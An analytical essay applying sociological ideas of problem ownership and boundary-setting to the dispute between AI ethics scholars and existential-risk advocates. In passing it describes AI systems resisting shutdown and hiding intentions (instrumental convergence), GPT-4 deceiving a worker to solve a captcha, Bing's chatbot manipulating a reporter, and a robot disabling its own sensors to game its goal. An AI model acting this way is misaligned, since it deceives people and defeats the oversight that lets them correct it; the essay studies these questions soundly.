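# Who defines the dangers of AI: problem ownership, shifting boundaries and the dispute between AI ethics and existential-risk advocates

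## How public problems acquire owners and boundaries

Researchers, campaigners, companies and governments disagree about what the central danger of artificial intelligence (AI) is. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about authority, including who gets to define the danger and how some harms come to count as part of it while others are left out. Sociologists have asked the same questions about drunk driving, child abuse and hate crime, and the concepts they developed from those cases also apply to AI.

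Two loose groups dominate the dispute. AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, though people disagree about how much non-catastrophic harm the term covers. Many in AI safety worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces that worry to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose concerns about highly capable AI were turned into a technical agenda by later researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the two literatures and found that algorithmic bias, fairness and harms to people were central to AI ethics, while most work on understanding a model's internal mechanisms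 belonged to AI safety alone.

The labels "AI ethics" and "existential risk" are partly a convenience, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) acknowledges when it divides researchers into those focused on immediate impacts and those concerned with existential threats. Work on aligning AI with human values sometimes counts as a third camp. The dispute continues, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that catastrophic-risk narratives obscure present conflicts over energy, water, labour and data.

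### What a constructionist analysis can establish

Most sociologists who study how public problems arise work in a tradition called constructionism. Earlier researchers started from a harmful condition, such as crime, and asked what caused it. Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse proposed a different starting point in *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They treated a social problem as the activity of claiming that a condition is intolerable and that institutions can manage it (Miller, 2018, *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*). People who make these claims in public are called claims-makers. Constructionists study how claims-makers organise, what causes they name, what evidence they cite and how their claims end up in laws and agencies.

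Spector and Kitsuse used an episode from the 1970s to argue that an analyst need not judge whether claims about a problem are adequate. Members of the American Psychiatric Association had to respond to charges that Soviet doctors were diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and putting them in hospital. The charges were well founded. A complete account of how American psychiatrists came to take up these abuses, including the professional politics involved, would not imply that the abuses never happened.

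Showing how people built a claim therefore does not show that the claim is false. *Making Hate a Crime*, Valerie Jenness and Ryken Grattet's book on American hate-crime law, states that the boundaries of a policy area are social constructions but the suffering underneath is real. In the AI dispute, we cannot learn the odds of extinction by tracing warnings about it to a small circle of philosophers, or how often algorithms discriminate by tracing the study of algorithmic bias to particular university departments.

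Constructionists do not always keep to this restraint. Best (2015), in *Beyond Case Studies*, observes that American concern about child molestation has come in waves, sometimes decades apart, and that similar crimes occurred in the quiet periods. He infers that attention had shifted while conditions had not changed much. The inference is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about how common the crimes were, which constructionists are supposed to avoid making. Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch named this habit "ontological gerrymandering" in 1985, because the analyst treats other people's claims as open to doubt but exempts the ones the analysis needs. Miller also complains that constructionists mostly study campaigns that led to institutions, and so implicitly decide which problems were real.

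These disputes matter outside sociology. Anyone who argues that a danger of AI gets too much or too little attention needs some view of how large the danger is, and they cannot get that from a history of the claims about it.

### Ownership and the drunk driver

In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drinking and driving, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield asked why Americans defined and tackled road deaths in one way when others were possible. His answer separates three things that people conflate in everyday talk, as Gardella (2009) explains in *Boire ou conduire*, a review of the French translation. Ownership is the ability, which only some groups have, to create or steer the public definition of a problem. Causal responsibility falls on whatever people see as producing the harm. Political responsibility falls on the public institutions that must deal with the problem. Later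 writers stress recognition. In a definition by Donileen Loseke that Miller quotes, a group owns a problem when the public treats that group as "the accepted authority on that problem".

Who owns a problem, what is blamed for it and who has to act on it are connected. An owner who blames road deaths on drivers' conduct looks to police, courts and driving lessons for a remedy. Another group might blame the same deaths on a steering column or a badly lit junction, and look to manufacturers and highway engineers. But the owner need not be the one at fault or the one who has to act. A group of bereaved parents can own the problem of road deaths while motorists are blamed for it and judges have to deal with it.

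In the United States, drivers took most of the blame for collisions from early on. McAndrews (2010) recounts in *Road Safety in the Context of Urban Development in Sweden and California* that the first motorists were wealthy people who used cars for sport, and that both experts and the public put collisions down to recklessness. Safety specialists borrowed from factory work the idea that some people are "accident prone". From the 1920s, the National Safety Council and the wider traffic safety movement spread the theory that accidents come mainly from individual behaviour. As traffic grew, engineers added traffic control and better road design to the remedies, but the focus on behaviour never faded.

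A rival movement for car safety formed in the 1960s around the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Its supporters defined the problem as injuries rather than crashes. A driver's mistake may cause a collision, but the strength of the vehicle affects who survives it, and manufacturers had been reluctant to build stronger vehicles. Gardella notes that even in a case of drunk driving, one could fault the car for starting, since a breath tester wired to the ignition would prevent the journey.

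Gusfield argued that research and law kept attention on the drinker. Moore (2017), in *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, summarises the result as a "drama of individualism" with the "killer drunk" at its centre, in which accidents come from a motorist's moral failings and hardly at all from institutions or physical surroundings. According to Gusfield, investigators looked for correlations between alcohol and fatal accidents, but measuring the danger of drunk driving also requires the number of drunken journeys that ended safely, which nobody had recorded. They gave much less study to the driver's age, sex and experience or to the type of road. Their reports listed other possible causes and admitted uncertainty about the size of the effect, but public speakers took up only the summary, turning a qualified finding into a settled fact on which to base policy.

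The sociologist Barry Schwartz noted in his review of the book that Gusfield did not deny that alcohol contributes to accidents or that something should be done about it. Gusfield was examining what else the definition of the problem left out. As an example, McAndrews notes that analyses commonly attribute about 90 percent of accidents to misbehaviour by road users, yet when a child runs into the road, people find it hard to blame the child and start looking for fault in the street.

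Swedish policy later shifted responsibility from individual road users to a broad set of "system designers" (Hysing 2021). McAndrews reports that in 1997 Sweden became the first country to adopt an official target of zero deaths and serious injuries on the road. In 2002 it had 5.8 road deaths per 100,000 people, against 14.9 in the United States. The gap is smaller when measured by distance driven, at 7.9 deaths against 9.4 per billion kilometres, and Sweden had been building suburbs with public transport, footpaths and cycle routes since the middle of the twentieth century. The contrast shows that there was a workable alternative to the American way of assigning responsibility, but not how many lives it saved.

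Gardella's main objection is that Gusfield's book analyses the dominant view of accidents at length but never gives the car-safety movement the same treatment. Readers cannot tell whether the driver-centred view won because its sponsors were powerful or because it suited what police, courts and the public could readily see. Gardella asks for symmetry, which means examining the winning and losing definitions by the same methods. An account of AI would repeat Gusfield's mistake if it analysed the rhetoric of extinction warnings but accepted their critics' rhetoric at face value.

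### Losing a problem and refusing one

Keeping ownership of a public problem takes continued work, because the press, the public and policymakers can attend to only so much, and concern about any one issue tends to fade as other campaigns compete for notice. Best suggests that owners have an advantage in this competition because they can bring out new slogans and initiatives that make an old problem seem fresh. They can still lose ownership when audiences stop deferring to people like them. At the start of the twentieth century, Protestant clergy were treated as authorities on many American social problems. By the middle decades psychotherapists were offering judgments on a wide range of them, and more recently economists and neuroscientists have joined in.

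Ownership of the drunk-driving problem changed more abruptly. In 1980 Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (MADD) in Sacramento, about four months after a hit-and-run driver with several drunk-driving convictions killed her daughter. Reinarman (1988), in *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem*, attributes the group's success to its members' standing and to timing. Hardly anyone could publicly oppose a grieving mother, so politicians could agree with one without risk, and a message of personal responsibility suited the Reagan years. Reinarman holds that drunk driving had barely existed as a major public problem before MADD, whereas Gusfield had already found a body of research and stern laws on the subject. Both accounts can be right, because the law defined drunk driving as a grave offence but judges and police often treated it lightly. Such leniency appalled Lightner.

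By 1997 the new consensus was itself weakening. Ross (1997), in *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem*, set aside the accident figures and explained the history through changes in how Americans thought about accidents and in who owned the problem. He thought drunk driving might be ceasing to be a public problem.

Organisations can disclaim a problem by backing a definition that puts the cause elsewhere. While MADD was rising, the Center for Science in the Public Interest was campaigning against the alcohol industry's advertising in the language of policy and corporations. That campaign threatened television networks' income from alcohol advertisers, while MADD's language of victims and violent killers did not. Alcohol producers came to support Lightner's efforts, and Reinarman counts the diversion of attention from the industry among the reasons the movement found such wide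 backing. The producers' support is evidence of their own interests, but it does not make MADD a front for them, because Lightner had her own reasons for campaigning.

### How a problem's boundaries move

Whoever owns a problem still has to say which cases it covers, and that range of cases is the problem's domain. The frame is the way claims-makers present the condition, including its causes, harms and remedies. Best's 2015 paper lists the ways one campaign can connect with another, and five of them concern domains and frames.

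| Move | What claims-makers do | Illustration from Best |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | Identify a new case as an instance of a familiar problem | Reporters class an attack as the latest school shooting |
| Domain expansion | Redefine an accepted problem so that it covers more kinds of case | A further thing that harms children becomes a form of child abuse |
| Domain contraction | Redefine a problem so that it covers fewer kinds of case | Critics argue that a phenomenon never belonged in the category |
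| Frame extension, or piggybacking | Apply a familiar frame to what people understand as a different problem | Campaigners present a newly noticed condition as discrimination |
| Frame dispute | Explain a shared concern in different ways | Moderates want modest reform and radicals want fundamental change |

In categorisation, people may argue over whether a given attack fits the existing definition of a problem, whereas domain expansion changes the definition. Domain expansion and frame extension are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Calling something "a form of abuse" could be domain expansion, if the audience thinks it is hearing about more of the same problem, or frame extension, if the audience thinks it is hearing about a new problem that resembles the old one. Since audiences differ, one campaign can be both at once.

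Best thinks that expanding an accepted problem is probably easier than arousing concern about a new one. A campaign for a new problem has to persuade people that the condition exists, that it is bad and that somebody should act. Once a category such as child abuse is broadly accepted, most of that persuasion has already happened. If everyone agrees that child abuse is wrong and that some further practice harms children, a person who refuses to call the practice abuse seems to be making excuses for it. Best offers this as an argument and has not counted how often such campaigns succeed or fail.

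The same logic explains why opponents so often warn of a slippery slope. Advocates may begin with a narrow definition that nearly everyone can support, then use its success to make wider claims. Knowing this, opponents may resist a modest proposal because of what could follow it, even when they do not object to the proposal itself.

Domain contraction has been studied far less than domain expansion. Best noted in 2015 that sociologists of social problems had not addressed it explicitly. He expected it to appeal to claims-makers for much the same reason as expansion does, because they don't have to attack the larger problem, only argue that one phenomenon was wrongly included in it. But his example involves a different process. In 1993 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan complained about "defining deviancy down", by which he meant that Americans had come to take for granted things they once considered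 serious problems. This kind of gradual change leaves very little record, unlike an explicit argument that a case is misclassified. The difference matters for lists of AI risks because a harm can drop off a list without anyone having argued that it should.

### Two worked cases

Child abuse is a clear example of a problem whose definition expanded. In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and several colleagues described the "battered-child syndrome", a pattern of injuries in young children beaten by their parents or carers. In 1974 the US Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act defined child abuse and neglect to also include mental injury, sexual abuse and negligent treatment. Doctors could see the original condition on an X-ray, but several of the additions required the judgement of a social worker or a court, so the wider definition brought in different experts.

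Best's *Threatened Children* examines how advocates in later campaigns over molestation, child pornography and missing children combined frightening statistics, compelling examples and expanding definitions. The missing-children campaigns of the 1980s show why the combination was powerful. Campaigners told stories of strangers abducting and murdering children, but the large totals they quoted also included runaways and children whom one parent had taken from the other. The stories and the totals may each have been accurate, but a listener who put them together would badly overestimate how often strangers abduct children.

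Hate crime is the more instructive case because it shows which groups were left out. In the 1980s, American legislators began to attach heavier penalties to crimes motivated by certain kinds of bias. At first, the idea of hate crime covered violence against black people, Jews and immigrants. It later expanded to include gays and lesbians, women and people with disabilities, but not union members, the elderly, children or police officers, although people attack them too. According to *Making Hate a Crime*, social movements explain the difference, because early on legislators left out groups if no movement had effectively drawn attention to violence against them.

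Jenness (1995), in *Social Movement Growth, Domain Expansion, and Framing Processes*, examined 32 projects against anti-gay violence sponsored by gay and lesbian organisations in the United States. The projects documented attacks, helped victims, ran public education campaigns and, in some places, organised street patrols. They also borrowed strategies and arguments from feminist campaigns against violence towards women, an example of frame extension used for domain expansion. Jenness concluded that domain expansion accompanies the growth of social movements and helps them present particular conditions as social problems.

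The study's design supports hardly any stronger word than "accompanies". All 32 projects belonged to one successful movement, so the study cannot show whether similar efforts by other groups failed. The excluded groups in *Making Hate a Crime* partly fill this gap, but they also expose a weakness in the explanation. The elderly and the police have well-organised advocates in the United States, so having an organisation cannot be enough, and the explanation depends heavily on the word "effectively". If the only evidence that a movement drew attention effectively is that its group got into the law, the explanation is circular. Avoiding this would require independent evidence of the effort, such as testimony at hearings or published counts of attacks.

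The later history better supports Best's view that accepted categories are easy to widen. Once the basic idea was accepted, a movement's involvement in drafting and campaigning was no longer critical. States that passed their laws late tended to cover more groups and more kinds of conduct than the first states had.

Three killings from 1998 show how much the label "hate crime" still depended on interpretation. In Jasper, Texas, white men with links to a supremacist group dragged James Byrd Jr., a black man, to death behind a truck. Near Laramie, Wyoming, attackers beat Matthew Shepard, a young gay man, and left him tied to a fence to die. The public understood both murders as hate crimes. Prosecutors charged neither as a hate crime, because the Texas offence already carried the maximum penalty and Wyoming had no hate crime law. At a school in Jonesboro, Arkansas, two boys who had set out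 to shoot girls killed four of them. News magazines called the shooting a youth crime or a schoolyard crime, and the debate that followed was about school violence and guns.

### Three questions for any change of boundary

These cases suggest three questions to ask whenever a problem's boundary moves. The first is who proposed the change. Movements put anti-gay violence into the hate-crime category, while later additions came partly from legislators improving on a neighbouring state's statute. An analyst who knows the proposer knows where to look for reasons and interests, though a proposer with an interest may still be right.

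The next thing to examine is the test people used to include one harm and exclude another. Supporters of hate-crime laws offered one when they argued, in the words of Representative John Conyers, that such crimes "send a message of intimidation to an entire community of people". A stated test is useful because anyone can apply it to the cases that were left out. The boys at Jonesboro chose their victims by sex, which is at least a reason to ask whether their crime met the test, but hardly anyone asked. Where the actual list doesn't match the stated test, something other than the test determined what was included. A list of catastrophic AI risks can be checked in the same way, harm by harm.

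Finally, the change often gives authority to people who never campaigned for it. Hate-crime laws gave police officers discretion over which assaults to investigate as bias crimes, and Californian police and sheriff's departments wrote their own working definitions, which differed substantially between departments.

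## What AI ethics scholars and existential-risk advocates each claim

AI ethics scholars and existential-risk advocates accuse many of the same companies of building systems that nobody adequately understands or supervises. The two groups disagree about what harm will follow, what causes it and who has to act. In Gusfield's account of drunk driving, the owner of a problem gets to settle these questions.

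### Machines with the wrong goals

Existential-risk advocates fear that people will permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and may die as a result. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that engineers have always built AI on a "standard model" in which people supply an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. A machine that is very good at this becomes dangerous if the objective leaves out something people care about.

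Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, reconstruct Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's mathematical version of this worry. In it, a person cares about several features of the world, but an engineer has a machine maximise a score that depends on only some of them, because the others are hard to measure. Under mild assumptions, continued optimisation eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off by their own standards, because the machine keeps raising the score by sacrificing the features left out of it. In the proof, the features are independent. When Hadfield-Menell presented it at Stanford in November 2023, members of the audience pointed out that the conclusion might not hold for real systems, where features are often linked.

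Language models raise a further worry because nobody specifies their goals. Developers train them to imitate human text, which people write for purposes such as persuading a reader or making a sale. Russell thinks that models may acquire such purposes from the text, and that "we have no way to find out what they are". His example was a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote pages of love declarations to a reporter and urged him to leave his wife.

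In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, argues that a machine could be vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, he reasons, so it would be odd if the result were the best possible brain. He also argues that such a machine may arrive soon. The most ambitious forecast of 2020 had a median about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

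His last premise is that the machine's goals may differ from ours unless developers take great care. This premise rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a more intelligent machine will not necessarily be kinder. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly every final goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to hide its intentions while it is still weak.

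Häggström concedes that none of this is proof. The largest gap is that the theses don't establish how any real system will behave. Even if almost any goal is possible, how often training produces a dangerous one is still an open question, and the answer depends on how developers train and test their models.

Competition is the other cause that existential-risk advocates name. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that drew more than 30,000 signatures, described AI companies as locked in an "out-of-control race". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the companies might like to pause but felt pressure to keep going. On this account, each company is trapped by its rivals, so the fault lies largely in the situation, which governments have to change.

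The signatories therefore asked for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree. They also wanted externally audited safety protocols, new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research.

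Good evidence is harder to define because the event in question would be irreversible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the usual reason for acting early, which is that with severe risks "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas.) Advocates therefore rely on theory, forecasts and small warning signs from tests, such as GPT-4 tricking a hired worker into solving a captcha for it. Häggström calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless, and their importance depends on whether the behaviour increases as the models grow. The letter's signatories dealt with the uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof to developers, who would have to justify their confidence that a system is safe and provide stronger justification for more capable systems.

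### Companies, data and inequality

AI ethics scholars start with the people AI systems have already harmed. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public discussion, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru listed false criminal accusations resulting from face recognition errors, the use of AI against refugees at borders, and companies that take artists' work without permission. She also spoke of Kenyan workers who had filtered ChatGPT's output. One had told a reporter that after five months he had lost his family because of his mental state.

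On this diagnosis, prejudice and inequality came first, and the technology reflects and amplifies them. Particular harms come from business decisions, such as gathering data on a scale that no one can document or buying labour where it is cheap. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, observe that researchers in this tradition see developers as having a high degree of control over what they build and hold them accountable for it. This differs sharply from the pause letter's picture of companies in a race, because underpaying data workers is a decision that someone can be named as having made.

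*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the remedy that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed in a 2024 paper of the same title. They want developers to give up on systems meant to do everything and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety". The reasoning comes from engineering, where engineers can test a bridge because somebody has specified its load. A system advertised for any task has no such specification to test against. Gebru and Torres add that these systems use a great deal of energy and that the environmental damage falls disproportionately on marginalised groups, who also suffer most from unsafe outputs.

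For AI ethics scholars, good evidence is mostly a record of something that has happened, such as a wrongful accusation, a worker's testimony or an audit showing that a hiring tool marks women down. This evidence is easier to check than a forecast, but it is less useful for assessing a danger with no precedent, and a collection of cases doesn't show how common the harm is.

The testing argument is a strong objection to any general assurance that a model is safe, since no finite set of tests covers every use. It is a weaker objection to particular tests, because people already check whether a general-purpose model discriminates between job applicants or can talk someone into something harmful. The two camps are closer on this point than their quarrels suggest, since the pause letter also criticized "unpredictable black-box models" and called for developers to carry the burden of proof.

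### Who claims the right to be heard

Russell began his testimony with his credentials, including more than 40 years in AI research. He said his recent work addressed how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". This opening combines the two main grounds on which existential-risk advocates ask for attention, technical expertise and the size of the stakes. In May 2023, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement relied almost entirely on the same two grounds. It contained no argument, so its force came from its signatories, who according to Goudarzi (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

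Existential-risk advocates can also claim a say in defining AI's dangers because they warned of them early. Torres, who belonged to the movement for years before turning against it, recalled that its members had struggled to interest Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. When both men raised the alarm in 2023, people who had done so a decade earlier could cite them as support.

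AI ethics scholars also say that they warned first and suffered for it. Gebru says that she lost her job over concerns that included the risks of language models. Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, focused on who bears the harm. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Bristow and colleagues quote Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who argued against existential-risk advocates that AI would probably not hurt elites before it had hurt "everyone else on the planet".

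Neither set of credentials settles the dispute. Someone can be skilled at building AI without being able to predict what societies will do with it, or know one harm closely without knowing how it ranks against others. The credentials also overlap, since Gebru and Mitchell are technical experts too.

### The pause letter and the reply

The pause letter brought the two diagnoses into direct conflict. Its opening sentence said that "extensive research" had shown that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" posed profound risks, and the accompanying note cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The four had criticised ever-larger language models for their environmental impact and biased training data, but had not suggested that the models were approaching human intelligence. The letter thus cited research on one problem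 as support for another.

The paper's authors objected within days. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, that the letter took questionable ideas for granted, and that its priorities suited the institute's supporters. In their joint reply, as Gebru later summarised it, they asked people to attend to synthetic text polluting the information everyone relies on, to exploited and displaced workers, and to harmful uses of AI in policing and at borders. Gebru herself would begin with labour and data.

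The Future of Life Institute answered its critics on 31 March. Its staff called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, harm to workers and environmental damage deeply concerning, and wrote that these and the larger risks "are not mutually exclusive challenges". They also suggested that the pause could cover systems above a threshold of computing power.

That answered Mitchell's complaint about definitions fairly well, but her complaint about priorities only in part. By the institute's own account, the pause would not affect systems already on the market, which were the ones doing the harm that the reply described. Some of the letter's other proposals, such as liability and independent auditing, would have applied to those systems. But the main demand was the pause, which offered little to a reader who cared mainly about the Kenyan workers.

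### Whether there was ever a schism

People often describe the dispute as a schism. Bender rejected the word in July 2023, in a post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism divides a body that was once whole, and her objection is that AI ethics and existential-risk advocacy were never one field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* still described a growing schism in December 2025.

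According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Existential-risk advocates' worry about control has older and quite different roots. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate the people who made them. Many members of the two communities have hardly dealt with each other.

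The word "schism" matters because it seems to call for reconciliation, which makes a critic look stubborn for refusing to reconcile with people she never joined. Bender's point also makes it harder to call the conflict a frame dispute, since that requires a shared concern. Häggström believes both sides share the aim that AI should benefit society and human welfare, but that aim is broad enough to include the companies as well. If the two sides share nothing more specific, the conflict looks more like a contest over which of two separate problems counts as *the* danger of AI.

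### Ideology and the terms of safety

Gebru and Torres went further than the reply to the pause letter and attacked the goal of building AGI itself. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance or transcend the human body. Effective altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have, and the longtermists among them hold that the value of present actions depends mostly on their effects on the far future.

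Torres explained longtermist reasoning using an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the reachable universe in the future, compared with about 1.3 billion now in poverty. Multiplying 10⁵⁸ by a chance as small as one in 10⁴⁰ still gives 10¹⁸ people, far more than have ever lived. For anyone who accepts this arithmetic, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any present harm.

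The historical part of Gebru and Torres's case concerns transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. They argue that discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, were passed down with it. They regard hopes of an AGI utopia and fears of an AGI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", because people from the same circles promote both and both make AGI seem the most important thing in the world. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, says on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the result is systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, built by people who use the language of safety to evade accountability.

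The genealogy can't settle whether the risk is real, because the origins of a claim don't show whether it is true. Eugenicist ancestry would not make the orthogonality thesis false. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold TESCREAL views, and Ozy Brennan questions in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative. Häggström adds that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism, since the possibility that AI kills everyone now alive within years is reason enough to worry. The testing argument, however, doesn't depend on the genealogy.

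In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They judged the field's technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, one that studies a system together with the institutions, incentives and power relations around it. Gebru and Torres treat "safety" as a word that companies have co-opted, whereas Lazar and Nelson wanted to reclaim it and broaden its meaning. Mike Solana, an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, opposed a broader definition. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he complained of a "purposeful confusion of terms" that put the survival of civilisation alongside the diversity of people in generated images.

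Häggström's essay is the fullest reply from the safety side. He had expected each camp to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics. His few counter-examples were a snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hinton's comparison of superintelligence with bias. Hinton had called superintelligence the more serious threat but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres quoted him without those closing words, and Häggström accuses them of malice.

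The omission does change how Hinton's view appears. But the asymmetry is weaker evidence than Häggström suggests, because people who already have the attention of ministers and newspapers have little reason to ask anyone else to step back. Bristow and colleagues also record dismissals in other forms, such as calling ethics concerns "pet issues". Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms is a separate, empirical question.

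Häggström also weakens his case with what he acknowledges is speculation about his opponents' psychology. He suggests that scholars used to seeing society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a threat that would kill everyone alike. This may be true of some people, but it dismisses a belief by describing the people who hold it. He objects to Gebru and Torres doing the same, and Gardella's demand for symmetry applies to his argument as well as theirs.

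### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues describe stereotypes of the two camps and then challenge them. The subject was sensitive enough that they withheld some of their references and did not name the people they thanked. They think the division stems partly from disagreement over how likely an uncontrollable AI is, because views about urgency, money, regulation and even the other side's good faith tend to depend on that estimate. Values also differ, so two people who agree on the odds of catastrophe could still disagree about what to do first. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals that people intend, lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers lean towards protecting those who are worst off now.

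Other questions divide people along different lines, including whether open-source models are dangerous, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic and how far anyone can steer a technology. Accelerationists, who fear that caution will delay the benefits of AI, belong to neither camp. Häggström thinks ethics and safety people should be natural allies against them. Torres groups accelerationists with those who warn of doom, because in Torres's view both want much the same future and differ over the odds of surviving AGI. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether the existential risk is real, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell took the same side against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

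Many people hold both concerns. Russell warned the senators of extinction, but he put bias first when he listed the risks of current systems, and he asked for rules that would also address present harms. The computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen is even harder to assign to one side. She co-wrote a 2022 paper on present-day AI as a factor in existential risk, which the pause letter cited alongside *Stochastic Parrots*. At the Stanford workshop she criticised alignment research for assuming a single set of human needs. In 2025 she and Margaret Mitchell, with others, co-wrote a paper against making AGI the field's guiding goal.

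Hadfield-Menell also used the mathematics of misaligned goals to argue for inclusion. He replaced the *n* features in his proof with *n* people, each of whom cares about a different feature. A system that optimises for only some of these people will then make the rest worse off, which is more serious than failing to benefit them. The doubt about whether the features are independent applies here too. Still, an argument at the foundation of technical AI safety leads here to a conclusion that an AI ethics scholar might have reached about recommender systems.

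The two-camp picture is somewhat useful for describing literatures and social networks, which do differ, but it is a poor guide to what any one person believes.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute has changed its position the most. Its 2023 letter requested a six-month pause. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed the call. The requirement for public buy-in gives the public a say that the 2023 letter had not spelled out. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns of replacing people in ever more roles and of concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The institute's critics were making similar arguments three years earlier.

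The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also outdated. Häggström proposed dropping them in 2024 because many experts expected the decisive breakthroughs within the decade, and Bristow and colleagues noted that discrimination isn't a short-term problem either. Some researchers accept a division of labour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers only severe risks and states that other risks are important too.

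Some of the criticism from AI ethics scholars has shifted from the ideology of AGI's promoters to AGI as a research goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), the group that includes Dori-Hacohen and Mitchell, argue that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy, whereas a shared goal should help it converge. This claim can be debated without discussing anyone's biography.

Some critics' early dismissal of language models as "spicy autocorrect" has become hard to defend as the models have improved. The rest of the ethics diagnosis doesn't depend on this low opinion of the technology, because developers can exploit data workers, and systems can discriminate, just as readily when the technology works well. Bender has kept to her position. In the slides for a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, she still put the term in quotation marks and urged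 humanities scholars to speak up about environmental damage and exploitative labour and to resist calls to use "AI" in their teaching and research.

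## How misuse became part of the catastrophe frame

Russell and Häggström describe a catastrophe that nobody intends, in which a machine causes harm because its goal was badly chosen. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The system does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user. In the 2010s researchers treated these as separate subjects. By 2026 company policies and American laws listed both weapons built with AI's help and AI systems that escape human control as catastrophic risks.

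### Accidents, then attackers

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set much of the early technical agenda for AI safety and limited it to accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. This definition left out misuse. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. They strongly supported work on security, fairness and privacy but classed these as different problems. They also avoided framing accidents in terms of catastrophe or extinction, arguing that talk of superintelligent machines was unnecessary and could become too speculative.

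Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) focused on attackers. It reported on an Oxford workshop of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It loosely defined malicious use as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and contrasted this with AI safety, which it said dealt with unintended harms. The definition required intent but set no minimum scale, so it covered a fraudulent email to one person as well as a swarm of armed drones or a government's surveillance of its citizens.

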